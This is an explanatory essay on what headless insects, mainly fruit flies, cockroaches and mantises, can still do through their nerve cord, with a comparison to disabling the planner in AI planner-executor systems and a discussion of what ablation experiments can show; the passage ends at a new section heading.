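# What headless insects can still do, and what AI systems can still do without their planners

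## The insect nervous system, planners and executors, and what removing a part can show

A decapitated insect does not die at once, and its body can still make organised movements. Much of the circuitry for those movements lies outside the head, in the ventral nerve cord, a chain of nerve centres in the thorax and abdomen that does roughly the work of a spinal cord. Biologists study headless insects to learn which parts of a behaviour the cord can produce alone and which depend on the head. Engineers who work on artificial intelligence run similar experiments, in which they disable the part of a robot or software agent that decides what to do next and measure what the rest can still do. Few researchers have compared the two directly, and the analogy may hold for only some systems.

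Encyclopedia articles report that decapitated insects can walk, groom and mate, but Simpson (2023) writes that headless flies "do not walk but can take a few steps if prodded" in *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila*, a review of the neurons that link a fruit fly's brain to its nerve cord. These statements can both be right because they concern different kinds of walking. Behaviour is spontaneous when it starts unprompted, evoked when it responds to a natural stimulus such as a touch, and driven when an experimenter supplies the missing command, for instance with a drug, heat or light.

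King, Boto and colleagues (2020) report in *Developmental loss of neurofibromin across distributed neuronal circuits drives excessive grooming* that headless flies left alone in an open chamber typically stand still or groom, so spontaneous walking is largely missing. The few steps they take after a prod are evoked walking. *Extensive and diverse patterns of cell death sculpt neural networks in insects* describes driven walking, in which headless flies walked slowly and erratically after researchers activated neurons that release octopamine, a chemical messenger. The flies did not use the tripod gait, in which three legs stay on the ground while the other three swing. To count as walking, a fly only had to cover one body length and move its legs in order from back to front at least once on each side. Neither Simpson nor an encyclopedia that counts these flies as walkers is wrong.

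Spontaneous behaviour can be hard to distinguish from evoked behaviour. A headless fly that grooms in an empty chamber, for example, may be responding to an unmeasured stimulus at the wound.

### The head, the neck and the cord

Biologists know the wiring of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* better than that of any other insect. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped the neurons and connections of one adult female with the brain and cord still attached. They report about 140,000 neurons in the brain and about 20,000 in the cord (Simpson's slightly older figures are 130,000 and 22,000). They counted only 1,316 descending neurons, which carry signals through the neck from the brain to the cord, and 1,849 ascending neurons, which carry signals the other way. There is roughly one descending neuron for every hundred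 neurons in the brain.

Simpson argues that these few descending neurons mostly convey what the fly should do, while circuits in the cord control the details of each movement. The anatomy fits this. Each leg has up to 70 motor neurons, the cells that make muscles contract, and thousands of local neurons that help to coordinate them. Descending neurons send less than a tenth of their output straight to motor neurons, and most of their influence passes through the cord's own circuits.

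Activation experiments support the same conclusion. When researchers switch on the "Moonwalker" descending neurons, a fly walks backwards, and separate neurons in the cord produce the sequence of joint movements. Descending neurons like these are called command-like because activating them artificially is enough to trigger a recognisable behaviour. Other descending neurons produce rhythmic grooming movements when researchers shine a light on them. The light is constant, so the rhythm must arise elsewhere. One candidate is a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythmic output, such as stepping, without a rhythmic input. Simpson also lists feedback loops and electrical properties of the descending neurons themselves as possible sources. However, some descending neurons that steer a walking fly fire in time with particular leg movements, which looks more like detailed control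 than a broad command.

Sensory neurons from the legs and body feed information directly into the cord. From the wiring, Bates and colleagues estimated how strongly each sensory neuron should affect the neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs. For most body parts, the strongest influence came from sensors in the same part. They conclude that the brain regions for learning and navigation are "supervisory but not essential for action". Wiring alone cannot prove this, and they say their estimates are no substitute for experiments. Cutting the neck is one such experiment, but a circuit in the cord will not necessarily run just because it is there. In *On the Role of the Head Ganglia in Posture and Walking*, a review mainly of cockroaches and flies, Emanuel, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) note that the cord's rhythm-making circuits rarely start without a mechanical or chemical stimulus.

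An insect's head contains two nerve centres, the brain proper above the gut and the gnathal ganglion (called the suboesophageal ganglion in older papers) below it. In cockroaches, locusts and stick insects, the two are separate and joined by nerve bundles that run around the gut, so a surgeon can remove one and spare the other. In flies they are mostly fused. Many descending neurons begin in the gnathal ganglion, but the number is unsettled. Emanuel and colleagues give roughly 180 pairs for the fly in one passage and 121 in another, and their total for the whole head, 350 pairs, is about half the current count.

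Insects that might loosely be called "brainless" behave very differently depending on whether the gnathal ganglion is still connected to the body. According to Emanuel and colleagues, insects that have lost only the brain walk in longer spontaneous bouts than intact animals, which suggests that the brain normally inhibits walking. In locusts, a cut through the neck, which also disconnects the gnathal ganglion, sharply reduces both spontaneous and evoked walking.

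Decapitation is a crude way to remove "planning". Along with the higher brain, it removes the gnathal ganglion, the eyes, the antennae and the head's hormone-releasing glands. A headless fly that fails to approach food has lost its sight and most of its sense of smell, as well as whatever circuit would have chosen to approach.

### Why an insect survives the cut

A decapitated person bleeds to death and stops breathing, but a cockroach does neither, as the physiologist Joseph Kunkel explains in Scientific American's *Can a Cockroach Live without Its Head?*. In an insect's open circulation, haemolymph, the equivalent of blood, washes around the organs instead of squeezing through tiny capillaries, so it needs much less pressure. After decapitation, clotting often seals the neck. Insects depend heavily on efficient clotting, according to *Innate humoral immune defences in mammals and insects*,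 because it limits both the loss of haemolymph and the spread of infection.

A headless cockroach can keep breathing because air enters through spiracles, small openings along its body. *Spiracular fluttering increases oxygen uptake* describes how a branching system of tubes, the tracheae, then carries oxygen to every cell. Kunkel says the cockroach's brain does not control this breathing. The animal can also live for weeks on one meal, since it uses no energy to keep itself warm.

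Drying out is a more pressing danger. King and colleagues write that headless flies survive until they dry out. The entomologist Christopher Tipping sealed the necks of decapitated cockroaches with dental wax to prevent this, and a couple of them lasted several weeks in a jar.

An animal in this state changes over time, which complicates any test of what it can do. Emanuel and colleagues describe cockroaches that stood with an over-extended posture immediately after surgery to sever the nerve bundles in the neck, then lost much of that extension over a few days. Testing the effects of the same cut on the first day and on the fourth may therefore produce different results.

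### Planners and executors

Many AI systems divide their work between a planner and an executor, which can be compared to an insect's head and nerve cord. The planner chooses goals or subtasks and their order. The executor carries out each subtask through movements, text or tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a calendar or a search engine.

Suppose someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The planner turns the request into a list: fill the kettle, boil the water, put a teabag in a cup, pour. The executor takes "fill the kettle" and works out the arm movements, which requires no information about the tea. Simpson uses a similar example for the nervous system, asking whether descending neurons carry the order "Eat!" or the detailed sequence of picking up a fork, skewering a tomato and chewing. Simpson expects researchers to find both.

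The distinction between spontaneous, evoked and driven behaviour also applies to a robot whose planner has been removed. The robot may stand idle until something happens, showing no spontaneous behaviour. It may close its hand when a person presses a cup into it, which is evoked behaviour. Or a person may drive it by typing "fill the kettle" straight into the executor, much as a biologist drives an insect by activating a command-like neuron. A claim that the robot can make tea without its planner means little unless we know who supplied the list of steps.

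Beheading a fly is an imperfect analogy for deleting an AI system's planner, because it also removes the fly's eyes, while an engineer can delete a planner and leave the cameras running. And if a single neural network does both the planning and the execution, there may be no separate planner to remove.

### What an ablation can show

An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables one part of a system and measures what the rest can do. If a behaviour survives, the remaining parts are sufficient for it under the conditions of the test. If the behaviour disappears, the removed part was contributing something, but the experiment does not show what the contribution was. The part may have stored the pattern of movement, or it may have supplied only a trigger, sensory input or the background excitation that keeps other circuits ready to act.

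What removing a part shows depends on the conditions of the test. After surgeons disconnect a cockroach's brain from its gnathal ganglion, the animal stands much like an intact one on level ground. Emanuel and colleagues report that the same animals fail every time on a steep, smooth slope. A researcher who tested them only on level ground might wrongly conclude that the brain adds nothing to posture.

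A behaviour's survival after a part is removed also doesn't show how the intact animal produces it. Simpson points out that activating some descending neurons triggers a behaviour, yet silencing them has no obvious effect. Other neurons may carry the same signal, or the silenced ones may matter only in circumstances nobody tested. A movement may also survive but no longer be useful, as when King and colleagues saw headless flies sweep their front legs towards where the head had been.

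The operation can also affect behavior. Decapitating a fly requires anaesthesia, so King and colleagues first checked that intact flies groom normally after anaesthesia. Without that check, they could not have told whether a change in grooming came from the anaesthesia or the missing head.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show how badly a careful ablation study can still mislead. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. They simulated the chip down to its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviours". They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. All three games still started after the loss of any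 one of 1,565 transistors, and none started after the loss of any one of another 1,560.

The remaining few hundred transistors are easy to misinterpret. Removing some of them stopped one game but left the other two running. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and presumably one game relied on that circuit during start-up in a way that the others did not. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, but a neuroscientist who found such a cell in a brain might well announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor". It would also be a mistake to call the 1,565 transistors whose loss made no difference useless, since the simulation covered only the start of three games and another program might need them.

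These conditions were close to ideal for an ablation. The removal was exact, and the chip has no randomness and cannot repair itself, while in a nervous system other regions may take over from a damaged one. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one simple operation, which supports testing narrow behaviours.

Jonas and Kording urge scepticism about generalising between processors and brains. They note that in worms and flies the loss of a single neuron can have marked effects. They also grant that removing a large piece of hardware, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, although they would not call the result understanding. Decapitation is a removal on that larger scale. Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that the decision to walk resides in the gnathal ganglion because walking stops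 without it. It applies much less to the claim that the cord is sufficient for righting, because a headless fly gets back on its feet after being knocked over.

When a behaviour disappears after a part is removed, researchers can narrow down the reason by restoring one thing the part may have supplied. If a headless fly walks once an experimenter activates neurons in its cord, then the cord must generate at least part of the stepping pattern, and the head had been supplying a command or some general excitation. Headless flies given octopamine stepped, but without the tripod gait. Either the head normally helps to coordinate the legs, or the chemical's broad effect is a poor substitute for the signals that some 1,300 separate neurons would have carried.

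## Fruit flies that groom and walk without a head

A headless fruit fly gets back on its feet when someone knocks it over. It also grooms when something bends one of its bristles or when dust settles on it. Simpson attributes these basic reflexes to circuits that lie entirely in the ventral nerve cord.

Headless flies aim their grooming at the right place. In *Simultaneous activation of parallel sensory pathways promotes a grooming sequence in Drosophila*, Hampel, McKellar and colleagues (2017) bred flies whose sensory neurons, mostly touch sensors, fire in response to light. They decapitated the flies and pointed an optical fibre at different parts of the back. Blue light on the rear made the flies groom their wings, and light further forward made them groom the notum, the upper surface of the thorax. There was no dirt for the legs to feel, so the choice of movement must have depended on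 which sensory neurons were firing. According to the review *Grooming Behavior as a Mechanism of Insect Disease Defense*, locusts also still perform complete aimed scratching after a cut that disconnects everything in front of the middle segment of the thorax.

Losing the head changes the order of grooming. An intact fly covered in dust cleans its eyes first, then its antennae, abdomen, wings and notum. Hampel and colleagues think the dust triggers all these movements at once and that each movement suppresses the later ones. To test this, they shone red light on the whole body for five seconds. Intact flies groomed their heads while the light was on and the rest of the body after it went off. Headless flies groomed the rest of the body while the light was on, so slow circuits for grooming the rear did not cause the delay in intact flies.

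This is an example of release, in which a behaviour appears or strengthens when an experimenter removes the part that was inhibiting it. It doesn't show where the inhibition comes from, because decapitation removes both the brain and the sensory neurons on the eyes and antennae that would have triggered head grooming.

Walking is harder to elicit than grooming. A prod produces only a few steps, and researchers have to supply a signal to get more. For one experiment in *Extensive and diverse patterns of cell death sculpt neural networks in insects*, they engineered the neurons that release octopamine to fire when warm, then put headless flies on a heated plate. Thirteen of 18 flies walked, compared with one of 19 whose octopamine neurons did not respond to heat. The criterion for walking was lenient, since a fly only had to travel one body length with its legs moving in order. The flies did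 not use a tripod gait. They went forwards, sideways or backwards, and most turned or walked in circles, probably because their steps varied in length.

These flies still had parts of some brain neurons. Some neurons in the head have a long axon, the fibre that carries their signals, running down into the cord. Decapitation cuts the axon but leaves its lower end in place, and the heat also activated the severed axons of octopamine neurons from the brain. In a second group, only neurons inside the cord responded to heat. Nine of those 17 flies walked, though they covered less ground.

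### Sending commands into a headless body

Severed axons also allow a more precise experiment. If an experimenter makes the cut end of one type of descending neuron fire, the cord receives that neuron's command and nothing else from the brain. Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) did this with three sets of command-like neurons in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*. In an intact fly, the four Moonwalker neurons (MDN) trigger backward walking, a pair called DNp09 triggers forward walking, and a pair called aDN2 triggers antennal grooming.

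For each set, they bred flies in which those neurons fire in response to laser light. They fixed each fly in place above a ball that floated on air and turned under its feet when it walked, and recorded ten trials. Then they cut off its head with a splinter of razor blade, sealed the neck with glue to stop it drying out, waited at least ten minutes and recorded ten more. They tested five flies from each line and five control flies in which the light activated no descending neurons. Because they tested the same flies before and after the cut, differences between individuals cannot explain the results.

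After decapitation, the experimenters discarded any fly with a leg that was immobile or made no coordinated movements of its own. The results therefore describe headless flies in good condition. This selection is reasonable for studying what the nerve cord can do, but the results would be misleading as an estimate of how a typical headless fly behaves.

Under MDN stimulation, headless flies were about as likely to walk backwards as they had been when intact, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.265). Decapitation had therefore not simply left them unable to walk. But with only five flies, the test could have missed a moderate decline in backward walking.

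When the laser activated DNp09, headless flies no longer walked forward but contracted their abdomens instead. Stimulating aDN2 no longer produced antennal grooming and only made the flies bring their front legs towards the neck. Headless control flies made neither movement in response to the light, so the severed axons were still passing signals to the cord.

The grooming result is the weaker of the two, because a headless fly has no antennae to groom. Some of the loss comes simply from removing the antennae and the signals they would have sent when the legs touched them. The remaining movement resembles the sweeps towards the missing head that King and colleagues saw in headless flies left alone. This objection does not apply to forward walking, since the fly still has all six legs and a ball to walk on.

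### Why some commands fail

Braun and colleagues suggest that DNp09 and aDN2 depend on help from other descending neurons. Descending neurons send their axons to the cord, but most also have branches that form connections inside the head, mainly in the gnathal ganglion. Through these branches, one descending neuron can activate others, which send their own signals to the cord. Decapitation removes these connections. The light can still activate DNp09's severed axons, but DNp09 can no longer activate the other descending neurons.

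The researchers had evidence for this before they decapitated any flies. They stimulated each set of command-like neurons in intact flies while recording, under a microscope, the activity of other descending neurons whose axons pass through the neck. All three sets activated additional neurons, DNp09 most strongly, aDN2 slightly less and MDN least. The extra activity might have come from signals that travelled down to the nerve cord and back up, so they cut the cord in some flies and stimulated DNp09 again. The other descending neurons still became active, so connections in the brain are enough to activate them.

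The number of connections follows the same order. In a map of the fly brain, DNp09 connects directly to 32 other descending neurons, aDN2 to 23, and MDN, the set whose behaviour survived decapitation, to 14.

Laser light could make neurons fire more strongly or steadily than they would naturally, which could activate partner neurons that are normally silent. Braun and colleagues therefore compared neural activity during laser stimulation with activity in the same flies during natural behaviour. The patterns were largely similar for backward walking. For forward walking, most of the neurons behaved alike in both conditions, but DNp09 stimulation also strongly activated a small group that was silent when flies walked without stimulation.

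Three sets of neurons are too few to establish a rule, so Braun and colleagues used the wiring map to choose nine more. They predicted that after decapitation, neurons with many descending partners ("broadcasters") would lose their effect, while neurons with few or none ("standalone" neurons) would keep it. The table gives the outcome for all twelve sets.

| Neurons stimulated | Intact fly | Headless fly |
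|---|---|---|
| DNp09 | Walks forwards | Contracts abdomen |
| aDN2 | Grooms antennae | Moves front legs towards neck |
| MDN | Walks backwards | Walks backwards |
| DNb02 | Turns | Briefly flexes front legs |
| DNa01 and DNa02 (two sets) | Turns | Does not turn |
| DNp42 | Retreats backwards | Does not retreat |
| aDN1 | Grooms antennae | Moves front legs without coordination |
| DNg11 | Rubs front legs | Rubs front legs |
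| oviDN | Curls abdomen downwards | Curls abdomen downwards |
| Mute | Extends egg-laying organ | Extends egg-laying organ |
| DNg14 | Dips and vibrates abdomen | Dips and vibrates abdomen |

All nine predictions held. The clearest contrast is between DNb02, which connects to 20 other descending neurons, and DNg14, which connects to none. Earlier work on the giant fibres, a pair of very thick descending neurons that trigger an escape jump, also fits, because each has only three or four descending partners and they work in headless flies.

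Correct predictions from a wiring map are good evidence, but the two groups also differ in complexity. Most of the movements that survived are simple and involve one part of the body, such as curling the abdomen, while most of those that disappeared require several legs to work together. Perhaps decapitation disrupts complicated movements more for some other reason, such as the loss of sensory input from the head, and these movements also happen to have well-connected neurons. Braun and colleagues suspect that the size of a neuron's network reflects how many joints its behaviour has to control.

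Backward walking may be less complicated than it looks, so its survival without the head may not be a real exception. Braun and colleagues amputated the ends of different pairs of legs in flies that still had their heads. They found that MDN-driven backward walking needed only the hind legs to move actively, while DNp09-driven forward walking could work with any two of the three pairs.

DNp09 is also an odd neuron to treat as the command for forward walking. Other researchers who activated it saw flies stop or freeze. Braun and colleagues saw this too, mostly in flies bred to make more of the light-sensitive protein. Simpson describes DNp09 as part of the circuit for pursuing a mate and for deciding whether to run or freeze when a predator approaches. The failure of headless flies to walk forward when DNp09 is activated is therefore weak evidence that the cord cannot produce forward walking.

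### Forward walking without a head

The nerve cord can produce forward walking without the brain. Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, activated two other types of descending neuron in decapitated flies, DNg100 (which they call BDN2) and DNg097 (oDN1). Both types started robust forward walking. Like Braun and colleagues, they also found that activating DNp09 neurons with light no longer produced forward movement after decapitation.

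The study by Sapkal and colleagues also suggests why. They describe DNp09 as making intact flies walk forwards while turning. In their simulation of the fly's brain, based on its wiring, DNp09 strongly activated several other descending neurons, including DNg097. When they stimulated DNp09 in real flies together with Foxglove, a brain neuron that makes walking flies halt, the flies stopped moving forwards but kept turning on the spot. In the simulation, DNg097 was the only descending neuron activated by DNp09 that Foxglove silenced.

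DNp09 therefore seems to produce forward walking at least partly by activating DNg097 inside the head, while other partners, including DNa02 and DNb02, produce the turn. Decapitation breaks the link between DNp09 and DNg097, but shining light directly on DNg097 still makes the headless fly walk.

This explains the results better than counting partners does. Braun and colleagues mention that DNg100 and DNg097 have similar connections to other descending neurons and that both are interconnected with DNp09. This might mean that they also have many partners, in which case counting partners would have predicted that headless flies would fail to walk under their control. A descending neuron's connections in the cord must matter too. A neuron with many partners in the brain could still have a strong connection of its own to the walking circuits.

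This driven walking could still depend on feedback from the legs. Each step changes the joint angles and the load on the foot, and sensory neurons signal these changes to the cord. This sense of the body's position and effort is called proprioception. A headless fly might walk only because the feedback from one step triggers the next, without any rhythm generator in the cord.

The preprint *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* (2026) takes up this question. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes how Salil Bidaye's team, which also carried out the 2024 study, filmed headless flies with high-speed cameras. Some flies stood on an ordinary surface and some on a slippery one, where the legs cannot easily affect each other through the ground. The team suspended others in the air or cut off their legs halfway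 along the femur, the long upper segment. Shining light on DNg100, DNg097 or MDN produced walking movements in every condition, and the amputated flies moved their stumps. On solid ground, DNg100 and DNg097 drove the flies forwards and MDN drove them backwards.

"Walking" here means rhythmic stepping movements, because the flies are suspended in the air. The experiments reduce sensory feedback from the legs but don't eliminate it, since a stump still has sensors near the body. Even so, stepping does not depend on contact with the ground or on a complete leg. The team concludes that each leg has its own central pattern generator, whose natural rhythm shows when feedback from that leg is weak.

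Specific commands such as DNg100 make headless flies walk better than octopamine does, so much of the disorder under octopamine probably comes from the chemical's broad effect rather than from an inability to coordinate walking without a head. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* likewise suggests that headless flies often move without coordination because they lack input from descending neurons.

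Experimenters drove all of this walking. A headless fly has the circuits for stepping forwards, but it generally stands still because nothing in its body supplies DNg100's signal. In intact flies, Sapkal and colleagues found that DNg100's activity rises and falls with forward speed and that silencing these neurons slows the fly down. Silencing DNg097 did not slow it, perhaps because other neurons can have the same effect or because flies use DNg097 only in certain situations.

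### How three neurons can turn a steady signal into steps

Constant laser light gives the nerve cord a steady signal, yet the legs swing back and forth several times a second. Biologists have long attributed this rhythm to central pattern generators, but they had not identified the neurons of a walking generator in any animal. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, looked for these neurons by simulating the fly's nerve cord.

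They started from a wiring map of a male fly's cord and kept the neurons relevant to the front legs, 4,604 of them with about 3.8 million synapses. Each simulated neuron has a firing rate, *r*, which changes according to a rule that can be written in simplified form as

τ · d*r*/d*t* = *f*(input) − *r*

A neuron's input is any stimulation from outside plus the firing rates of the neurons that connect to it, each multiplied by the number of synapses. Contributions from excitatory neurons are positive and those from inhibitory neurons are negative. The function *f* converts the input into a target firing rate, which is zero until the input reaches a threshold, then rises and levels off at a maximum. The neuron's firing rate moves towards this target, and the time constant τ sets how slowly it does so.

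The wiring map does not give the threshold, maximum rate, time constant or sensitivity of any neuron. Pugliese and colleagues drew these values at random from biologically plausible ranges and ran the simulation many times. A result that appears in most runs is unlikely to depend on one particular set of values. None of the simulated neurons could produce a rhythm by itself, so any rhythm had to come from the connections between them.

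The researchers gave a constant input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn and scored the rhythm in the leg motor neurons from 0 to 1. Most had little effect. Only 37 scored above 0.5, and DNg100 was among the highest scorers. The rhythm persisted when they added random errors of up to 10 per cent to the connection strengths, so the result did not depend on exact synapse counts.

DNg100 connects to more than 1,400 cells in the cord, far too many to trace by eye. To find out which ones mattered, Pugliese and colleagues silenced one neuron at a time in the simulation. If the rhythm continued, they removed the neuron permanently, and if it stopped, they put the neuron back. They repeated this until they could remove nothing more without losing the rhythm. In 636 of 1,024 attempts, the procedure ended with the same three neurons, two excitatory cells called E1 and E2 and an inhibitory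 cell called I1. They produce a rhythm as follows:

1. DNg100 fires steadily and excites E1. It has no direct connection to E2 or I1.
2. E1 excites E2 through a very strong connection of 539 synapses. E2 takes a moment to respond, so its activity rises slightly later.
3. E2 excites I1. After another short delay, I1 inhibits both E1 and E2, and they fall quiet.
4. I1 has now lost the input that kept it active, so its inhibition fades. DNg100 is still firing, and E1 becomes active again.

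The cycle repeats for as long as DNg100 keeps firing, and it depends on the delays. If I1 responded instantly, excitation and inhibition could settle into a balance, with all three cells firing at a constant rate. Because the inhibition arrives late, E1 and E2 become very active before it takes effect, and it then lasts long enough to shut them down. People produce a similar cycle in an unfamiliar shower when the water takes several seconds to respond to the tap. They turn the heat up too far, then down too far.

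E1 and E2 also connect to the leg's motor neurons. Because E1 and E2 peak at slightly different times, the muscles they control contract at different points in the cycle. In the simulation, the muscle that swings the leg forwards and the muscle that pulls it back were active at consistently different times, much as in other walking insects.

The simulated rhythm was about as fast as the stepping of real flies, roughly 7 to 15 steps per second. This match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the speed depends on the time constants the researchers supplied. They based the range of constants on measurements of fly neurons and did not tune it to produce walking, but a different range would have given a different speed.

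### How much of the circuit is real?

The three-neuron circuit is a hypothesis about how the living fly works. Each of the six legs has a copy of the circuit. When Pugliese and colleagues repeated the procedure with a map of a female fly's cord, they again found the two excitatory cells, E1 and E2. The most common result in the female was a four-neuron circuit containing E1, E2, another excitatory cell and a different inhibitory cell.

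The role of the inhibitory cell, I1, is less certain. Silencing E1 or E2 in the complete simulation stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over. I1 is thus part of a circuit sufficient for the rhythm, although the full network can produce the rhythm without it. Silencing I1 alone would wrongly suggest that it plays no part.

Nobody had silenced E1 or E2 in a living fly when Pugliese and colleagues wrote their paper, because the genetic tools to target them did not exist. If the hypothesis is right, silencing either one should stop the stepping that DNg100 produces. The simulation also leaves out chemical messengers such as octopamine, direct electrical connections between neurons, and any ability real neurons may have to produce rhythms by themselves.

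They could test two other predictions in headless flies. One was that stronger input to DNg100 would produce a faster rhythm, as it did in the simulation. When they brightened the laser on seven headless flies, the flies walked faster and stepped more often, although the difference in stepping between medium and high brightness was small enough to be chance. Other neurons in the cord must help control speed, because in the simulation the three-neuron circuit alone kept the same rhythm whatever the input.

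The other test was more demanding because nobody had investigated what the neurons did. The simulation predicted that a type called DNb08 would also produce rhythmic leg movements. It did so in headless flies, but instead of walking they waved their legs about, as insects do when they have lost contact with the ground. They did this more reliably when the researchers took the ball away. The simulation had correctly predicted the rhythm but could not show its function. When the researchers repeated the removal procedure for DNb08, they most often got a circuit of five neurons that again included E1 and E2. Pugliese and colleagues suggest that walking, searching and perhaps grooming all use the same core circuit in each leg, with different neurons added for each behaviour.

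Bidaye's team reached a partly different answer by tracing the connections of descending neurons that start or stop walking in headless flies. According to The Transmitter, they identified a circuit of five neurons for each leg. Only one of the five belongs to the three-neuron circuit, and two belong to the DNb08 circuit. The overlap is encouraging because the methods are so different, but the teams have not settled which neurons form the core. Ronald Calabrese, a biologist not involved in either study, points out that Bidaye's method may have missed neurons because it considered only direct connections with descending neurons.

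The three-neuron circuit also differs from the traditional explanation of such rhythms, in which two groups of neurons inhibit each other and take turns being active. The neuroscientist Rune Berg told The Transmitter that he found the absence of this arrangement "a bit surprising". A loop with a delay can produce a rhythm without mutual inhibition. In theory, two neurons would be enough, one excitatory and one inhibitory, if the excitatory neuron could also excite itself. Fly neurons rarely connect to themselves, which would explain why the smallest working circuit has two excitatory cells.

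### What a walking fly needs besides a rhythm

The simulation does not produce walking. When Pugliese and colleagues activated DNg100 on both sides, the left and right front legs each had a rhythm, but the two rhythms had no consistent timing relative to each other. A fly with this problem could easily lift both front legs at once. Some important leg muscles were also inactive or had no rhythm, including the main muscles that bend the tibia, the segment below the femur.

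Headless flies driven by DNg100 coordinate their legs better than the simulation does, so at least some of what the simulation lacks must lie in the cord or the legs. Bidaye's team found one candidate in neurons that receive signals from the five-neuron circuit, cross the cord and inhibit the matching circuit on the other side. This inhibition could make the left and right legs alternate. Pugliese and colleagues' simulation also included neurons that connect the two sides, but they did not synchronise the legs. The simulation had no body, whereas real legs push against the ground and send back information about load and position.

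How much this feedback matters depends on the command. Bidaye's team found that headless flies driven by DNg097 or MDN needed proprioception to coordinate all six legs. Feedback was also necessary for slowing down. The flies walked faster when the team stimulated several types of descending neuron together, although Pugliese and colleagues also increased walking speed by stimulating DNg100 alone with brighter light. A single command is enough to make a headless fly walk, but an intact fly has many and can combine them.

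The brain also affects the form of each step. Bidaye's team concludes from its experiments with headless flies that signals from the brain and the load on the foot both help to coordinate the joints within a leg. To steer, the brain adjusts the stepping cycle generated by the cord on one side of the body. *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila* describes how a fly can turn by taking longer strides with the legs on the outside of the curve or shorter strides with those on the inside. Descending neurons called DNg13 can produce the longer strides, and others called DNa02 can produce the shorter ones.

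If DNa02 turns a fly by shortening its strides, it may have little effect on a fly that is not walking. That could explain why Braun and colleagues' headless flies did not turn when the laser activated DNa02. Braun and colleagues attributed this to the loss of DNa02's partners in the brain. Activating DNg100 and DNa02 together in a headless fly would help to separate the two explanations. If the fly walked in a curve, DNa02 could steer a walking fly without those partners. If it walked straight, Braun and colleagues' explanation would be stronger. Pugliese and colleagues suggest including the connections between descending neurons in future simulations, which the brain-and-cord map by Bates and colleagues makes possible.

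The brain also has to prevent conflicting commands. Braun and colleagues found that descending neurons form groups associated with different behaviours, such as walking, grooming and take-off. These neurons mostly excite others in their own group and inhibit those in other groups. For instance, the group linked to take-off strongly inhibits one linked to walking. These connections are in the head, so decapitation removes them along with the commands.

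Neurons in both the brain and the cord can stop a fly from walking. Sapkal and colleagues found that flies halt during feeding when neurons in the brain inhibit the commands for walking. During grooming, flies rely instead on six "brake" neurons in the cord, one for each leg. When the researchers activated these neurons, a leg on the ground locked in place, while a leg in mid-air completed its swing and froze as it landed. The brake neurons also stopped the backward walking that MDN produces. Since MDN can drive that walking through the cord alone, the brake probably acts in the cord too.

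## Mating behaviour in headless mantises, crickets and flies

Headless fruit flies rarely walk until an experimenter supplies a command, but a male praying mantis starts making copulatory movements some minutes after losing his head, without any stimulation. Matsumoto and Sakai (2001), in *Brain Control of Mating Behavior in the Male Cricket Gryllus bimaculatus DeGeer*, treat reproduction as an exception among insect behaviours. Crickets without a brain do not fly, swim, sing or run away from wind, although a hard pinch on the leg still makes them run or jump. Yet mantises, cockroaches, crickets and locusts all make long-lasting rhythmic movements of the abdomen and genitals after decapitation or a cut through the nerve cord.

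### Release in the praying mantis

The best-known mantis experiments were carried out by the physiologist Kenneth Roeder, who got the idea from a course he took in 1932. Dethier recounts in *Kenneth David Roeder* (1993) that a demonstration there involved removing parts of the brain from dogfish, worms and lobsters, and that Roeder noticed some kinds of behaviour increased afterwards. He decided to try the same thing on mantises. By removing particular nerve centres in the head, he could make males perform copulatory movements continuously and make both sexes walk.

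The gnathal ganglion was the important centre for mating. Prete and Wolfe (1992) summarise Roeder's 1935 report in *Religious supplicant, seductive cannibal, or reflex machine?*, a history of ideas about the mantis. Males without this ganglion lost some muscle tone and walked about while making copulatory movements. They also grasped any rounded object they met and made "violent attempts" to copulate with it. Roeder then cut the abdominal nerve cord at various levels. The claspers that grip the female and the cerci, a pair of feelers at the tip of the abdomen, kept moving as long as the last abdominal ganglion was intact. The last abdominal ganglion is therefore sufficient for these movements. The gnathal ganglion normally inhibits them, so removing it releases them, just as removing the head releases rear grooming in fruit flies.

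In 1960 Roeder, Tozian and Weiant recorded from the nerves that supply the genital muscles of mantises and cockroaches. *Efferent Nerve Activity in the Roach, Periplaneta americana* (Milburn, Weiant and Roeder, 1960) describes how the firing of these nerves changes in cockroaches after decapitation. In an intact animal, only a few fibres fire, slowly and regularly. Decapitation causes a brief discharge from the injury, and then activity returns to its earlier level. Five to fifteen minutes after the cut, more fibres begin to fire, and the firing gathers into bursts. The bursts become rhythmic, speed up for about half an hour and then usually continue at a steady rate for hours. In many experiments the researchers had cut the nerve beyond the electrode, so they were recording signals leaving the ganglion, not sensory signals from the genitals.

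Dethier regards the 1960 recordings as conclusive evidence that the last abdominal ganglion generates a coordinated pattern by itself. Milburn and colleagues are a little more cautious. They found no obvious coordination between the bursts in different branches of the nerve, although the genitals moved in an orderly rhythm.

Milburn and colleagues offered two explanations for the delay. The severed inhibitory neurons may keep firing for several minutes because of the injury, or an inhibitory hormone from the head may take time to disappear. They also produced the bursts without cutting the cord, by treating it with an extract of the corpora cardiaca, hormone-releasing glands in the head. The bursts appeared after a similar delay in about sixty preparations and faded after roughly an hour. These results make injury an unlikely cause. However, the extract worked in the head and anywhere along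 the cord, and they could not see how an ordinary nerve pathway would respond that way. They had good evidence that something from the head inhibits the circuit, but did not know how the inhibition travels.

### What the headless male has lost

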